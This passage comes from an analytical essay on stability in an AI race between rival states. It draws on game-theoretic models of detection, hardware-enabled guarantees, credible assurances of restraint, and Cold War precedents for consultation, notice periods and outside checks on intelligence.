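| 3% | 3.5 months |
| 5% | 16 months |
| 10% | 46 months |
| 25% or more | Any delay |

If a company used its models internally for four months before releasing them, pacing would be impossible at a 3% risk but still possible at 5%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing their internal progress, for instance by giving access to an outside evaluator such as METR, which assesses advanced AI models. Rivals would then learn of a firm's progress sooner, and the firm would not have to publish its methods.

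The model probably understates how much secrecy matters to states. It assumes that a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release, but a government could use one for espionage or weapons design as soon as it worked.

Both papers are about profit-seeking firms, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest only in footnotes that the results may apply to the United States and China. A firm that falls behind loses profits, but a state may fear for its survival, which would make stopping first more frightening. States would therefore probably need more trust or faster detection than these firms do.

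### What early detection is worth to a state

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model states directly. They propose fitting AI chips with tamper-resistant devices that could prove what the chips had computed, or block forbidden uses. Two rival powers have agreed to limit AI, and each could try to cheat. Mutual restraint is worth 1 to each, winning a race is worth U, and losing it is worth 0. A race has a probability d of ending in a catastrophe, which is also worth 0. If w is the chance that the first state to defect wins the race, provided there is no catastrophe, neither side gains by defecting from a working agreement as long as

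U × (1 − d) × w < 1.

Faster detection lowers w. If the other side notices the cheating at once and starts racing, w stays close to 50%, but if the cheater has a year's head start, w could be much higher. With U at 1.5 and d at 10%, the agreement is stable as long as w is below 74%.

The condition applies when a state is sure that its rival is keeping the agreement. The same payoffs show how detection affects a state that isn't sure. If each state has an even chance of winning when both defect, the tipping belief depends on w as follows.

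| First defector's chance of winning | 50% | 55% | 60% | 70% | 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tipping belief** | 100% | 79% | 58% | 17% | 0% |

A state that would detect a rival's push for a breakthrough early can tolerate strong suspicion, because it would lose little by waiting for proof. Faster detection therefore protects restraint even if it never removes the suspicion.

These results depend heavily on how much a state wants to win. If U is 2, the agreement is stable only while w is below 56%. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to other people than have AI destroy everyone. Counting the two outcomes as equally bad may make racing look less attractive than it is.

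Their two kinds of device have opposite weaknesses. Devices that only report on chips leave each side with a lot of unrestricted computing power, so if the agreement broke down, both could immediately rush to do what it had forbidden. Devices that block forbidden uses would slow that rush, but a state that secretly found a way around them could race while its rival's chips were still locked, which would raise w.

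### The ambiguous years before AGI

Inspectors need something they can observe, but much AI progress is invisible from outside. Kreps, in a volume with colleagues, adds that private companies lead the work, so a foreign government could mistake a commercial decision for state policy. For both reasons, she considers the uncertain period before AGI more dangerous than its arrival.

Kreps thinks governments could follow each other's progress through published test results, some disclosure about models and evidence of how much computing power a rival is using. She doesn't ask states to open their laboratories. She also hopes governments will use AGI to simulate crises. If both sides had similar forecasts of where a blockade would lead, they might be less likely to misread each other.

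Her case for moving faster is weaker than her case for openness. She concedes that a state that is alone in disclosing its progress may lose out to one that hides it. In the same volume, Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners. He notes that some used to hold back a finished model for many months, but outside testing before release now typically lasts days or weeks. A faster race could therefore reduce the openness that is supposed to make it safe.

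The two also disagree about how long the ambiguous period will last. In 2025, Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. On his timetable the uncertainty would end sooner, but governments would have very little time to agree on what to disclose.

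### Convincing a rival about intentions

A government could know everything about a rival's technology and still not know what the rival would do with it. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage in AI to destroy them. They call this "restraint", meaning restraint in using an advantage rather than in seeking one.

A lying state can make the same promises as an honest one, so Patell and Guest consider costly signals, which are actions that would be too damaging for a lying state to take. But a lying state may be willing to accept a larger loss than an honest one. Suppose that a preventive war would inflict a loss of 50 on the United States. A peaceful United States, which gains nothing from dominating others, would accept a loss of up to 50 to avoid the war. An aggressive one that values domination at 100 would accept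 up to 150, since it would avoid the war and dominate its rivals later. The aggressive one would therefore be willing to send any costly signal that the peaceful one would.

A penalty is more useful if it falls only on a state that breaks its promise. In the example, the penalty would have to be greater than 100, and loss of reputation is unlikely to be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country strong enough to dominate the world would hardly need other countries' goodwill.

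This is part of what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A cost that matters to the United States today may be trivial once AI has made it vastly richer and stronger. They also describe a type-shift problem, in which a government's intentions change. A new president may want different things, and the same president may become more ambitious once domination is possible. A rival can learn only about the government that sends a signal, even if the signal is perfectly honest.

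Keeping many American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control could create a larger penalty. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. Patell and Guest admit that an aggressive United States might take the chips back by force.

Foreclosure guarantees would make the attack itself difficult or impossible. The United States could build AI systems that lacked the skills needed for an attack or reliably refused to help with one. It could also build weapons that could fire only after an enemy had attacked. Nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse reliably. A rival would also have to check that every known system complied and that no secret ones existed. Even a system that obeyed its limits could make a scientific discovery that led to a new weapon, or help build a successor without those limits.

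Less ambitious steps are possible now. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, including a covert one, and the Pentagon could accept closer oversight of its most secret weapons programmes. But a special rule for AI weapons might backfire by suggesting that the United States was close to having them.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful that assurances can work when a rival is unsure what AI can do. Suppose China would launch a preventive war only if it saw more than a 10% chance that the United States would use AI to destroy it. If China were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, American assurances would have to reduce the chance of hostile use to 10% or less. But if China saw a 50% chance that such an advantage was possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would gain it if it was possible, China could tolerate a 40% chance of hostile use.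 The assurances might not have to last forever, since China could expect to catch up.

Openness about technology can therefore undermine a state's attempt to reassure its rival. If the United States proved that its system worked, it would remove a doubt that had helped keep the peace. In the example, China's tolerance would fall from 40% to 20% even if its opinion of American intentions stayed the same.

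Reassurance has worked when it also reduced the power to attack. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe. Western governments could verify the withdrawal by watching the tanks leave, and an invasion would have been harder without them. An AI developer has no obvious equivalent, since it could copy a model before publicly deleting it.

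### Relying less on trust

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, but thinks promises would give them something to build on. They could start with dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States could also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others.

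Mazarr wants much better intelligence on foreign AI programmes and on who is responsible for AI-related attacks. If a terrorist group used AI to shut down a power grid, for example, quickly identifying the group could stop the government from blaming a rival. But if both countries hid their facilities, as he also recommends, each would find it harder to gather intelligence on the other's AI programme.

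His plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance lets one country dominate the other. He acknowledges that leaders might act rashly if they came to expect a sudden leap. The promises in his plan would therefore be hardest to keep when the two countries most needed them.

Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy relies on resilience and on defences against AI-enabled weapons, and it does not depend on how AGI arrives. If the strategy raised S in the first stag hunt from −30 to −7, the tipping belief would rise from 6% to 18%. A government that put the chance of danger at 17% after a warning would then still do better to wait.

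A country can adopt this strategy without its rival's agreement, and it protects against threats that spies miss as well as those they exaggerate. It does less to calm the rival. Backup power for a data centre threatens nobody, but China might see a system for defeating Chinese AI weapons as preparation for an American attack.

### Consultation, notice and outside checks

Governments can also agree in advance on what to do when one of them becomes suspicious. The Cold War offers some evidence about three such procedures, though nobody can test how a crisis would have gone without them.

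Consultation has the best record. The ABM Treaty led to a Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials met in private to discuss possible violations. In 1973 the United States noticed new Soviet silos that could have held missiles beyond the agreed limit. The Soviet Union said they were launch-control centres, and the United States kept watching until it accepted the explanation in 1977. It also complained that the Soviet Union might be testing an air-defence radar against ballistic missiles, and the activity stopped soon afterwards.

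Consultation failed for six years to settle the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar. It worked better when the accused state had an innocent explanation or could easily change what it was doing. The Standing Consultative Commission may also have succeeded partly because both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to keep the ABM Treaty.

A notice period requires a state to announce its withdrawal and then wait, which gives others time to persuade it to stay. North Korea gave three months' notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice expired, and an agreement the next year froze its plutonium production until 2002. But in January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of its notice in 1993. The United States gave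 six months' notice before leaving the ABM Treaty in 2002, and the delay did not change its decision.

A notice period is hardest to accept when a rival's breakthrough seems close. In the opening example, A's intelligence service thought that B was eight months from finishing its system. If A had to give six months' notice before resuming work, it would have only two months to respond, so it would be tempted to start in secret. An informal understanding may not require notice at all. Khrushchev announced the end of the test moratorium one day before Soviet tests resumed.

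Agreements can also include automatic penalties for violations. Patell and Guest point to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which a complaint of serious violation would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later as designed, but this did not save the deal. The United States had already left in 2018 without facing any such penalty, and Iran had long since exceeded the deal's limits on enriching uranium.

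Outside checks on intelligence have a mixed record. Panofsky's panel probably helped Kennedy hold back in 1961, but Team B, another group of outsiders, made American estimates worse. The inspectors in Iraq before the 2003 war were right, but the Bush administration did not trust them. An outside check therefore needs members with no stake in the answer and leaders who are willing to listen to them.

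Checks have worked best against false warnings of an attack already under way, because officers can quickly confirm or refute such warnings with other instruments. On 9 November 1979, American computers showed a huge Soviet missile strike after a training scenario entered the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars that would have detected real missiles, saw nothing, and recognised the error within minutes. No similar instrument exists for testing a report that a rival is months from superintelligence.

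Correct information cannot reduce fear if it does not reach the people who need it. Norway told Russia in advance about its launch of a scientific rocket in January 1995, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile attack, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the rocket fell into the sea.
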